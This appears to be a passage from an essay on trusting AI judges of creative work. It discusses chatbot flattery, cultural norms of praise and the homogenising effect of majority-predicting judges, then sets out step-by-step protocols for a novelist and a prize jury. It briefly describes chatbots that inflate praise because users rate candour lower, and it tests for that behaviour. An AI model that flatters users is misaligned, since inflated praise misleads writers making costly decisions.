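The ranking policy also depends on estimating quality from what people do after they try a song. If a shop used flattering AI scores instead and every song got the same score, every order would have the same expected downloads, and the policy would have no basis for choosing one. If the scores differed slightly, tiny errors could decide the order. For novels, a better measure would be the share of readers who buy the book after opening a free sample or, better still, the share who finish it.

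### Why candour could still go wrong

Users rate candid chatbots lower, which gives companies a reason to avoid candour, but developers could probably cut the worst flattery without losing users. One compromise is to give users a visible choice between criticism and encouragement. Authors who only want praise could still choose it, however, and they may be the ones who most need criticism.

Harsh feedback can also drive novices away, as some people's reactions to the cover-letter critique and the number game suggest. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that software for children might reasonably give more praise than software for professionals. A beginner who shares a first song with friends loses little by overrating it, so candid feedback can wait until a decision involves significant money or time.

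Cultures also differ in how often people praise, how strongly, and whether they praise effort or results. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore left the constants in their formula adjustable, so that someone could refit them to judgements from Seoul or Lagos. A single worldwide setting would probably make feedback sound cold in some places and gushing in others. Even with perfect tuning, a writer may misread "quite good" from a chatbot that follows another country's norms.

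The hardest problem is that even an accurate AI judge could narrow culture if everyone used it. Suppose 1,000 writers each have two drafts, a plain one that 55% of readers prefer and a strange one that the other 45% prefer. A judge that correctly predicts the majority's preference will recommend the plain draft to every writer. If they all follow its advice, the readers who prefer the strange drafts get none of them. A forecast such as "about 45 in 100 readers would prefer this one" would be just as accurate and would give the writer a reason to publish the strange draft. It is therefore better to ask an AI judge who would like a work than whether it is good, though AI judges have yet to show that they can answer that question well.

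### A protocol for a novelist

Suppose a novelist has finished a draft and written two possible opening chapters.

1. She writes down how many of five strangers she expects to want to read past the first chapter. (Judgement. People in the study of self-deception became more realistic after repeatedly comparing predictions with results.)
2. She gives a chatbot the ten pairs of good and damaged pages described above. If it picks the good page fewer than nine times, she ignores its verdicts. (Judgement, prompted by the finding that praise rises little as work improves.)
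3. In a new conversation, she shows it both openings without saying who wrote them or which she prefers. She then repeats this with the openings in the opposite order. (The evidence for hiding her preference is good. Swapping the order is a precaution.)
4. She asks for specific faults, checks each one against the text and ignores words like "nuanced". (The evidence is fairly good, since AI comments seem more useful than AI scores and praise for insight is often excessive.)
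5. She revises, then gives the first chapter to five strangers who read the genre and asks where they lost interest. (The peer review figures favour several people over any number of AI judges. The choice of five is a judgement.)
6. She compares their answers with her prediction before she cuts her hours at work. If all she wants to do is write another chapter, she can skip the whole protocol. (Judgement, based on the cost of each decision.)

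### A protocol for a prize jury

Suppose five jurors have to choose a winner from 300 short stories.

1. They remove the authors' names, then discuss six stories from earlier years until they agree on what the prize is for. (Judgement. OpenAI's checks on its rubrics are the nearest evidence.)
2. Three jurors read each story, so each juror reads 180. They read in batches of ten, shuffled differently for each juror, and nominate two from each batch. (Forced choices prevent inflation by arithmetic, and the piano competition supports varying the order. The batch size is a judgement.)
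3. Stories with at least two nominations go on the longlist. If the jurors agreed no more than chance would predict, that would be about 31 stories, and it would be more if they agreed more often. Each juror can also add one story that nobody else nominated. (Judgement, to protect unusual work.)
4. All five read the longlist and submit private rankings before they discuss it. (The voting experiment supports this, though it involved comments on a news site.)
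5. AI may comment on the clarity of the jurors' written reports but may not see the stories or rank them. The prize publishes this rule. (The ICLR 2025 trial supports this use. Keeping AI away from the stories is a judgement.)
6. The jurors vote. Before the next prize, two new readers read 30 of the rejected stories, chosen at random and mixed with ten from the longlist, without knowing which are which. If they like the rejects just as much, the jury changes its method. (Judgement.)
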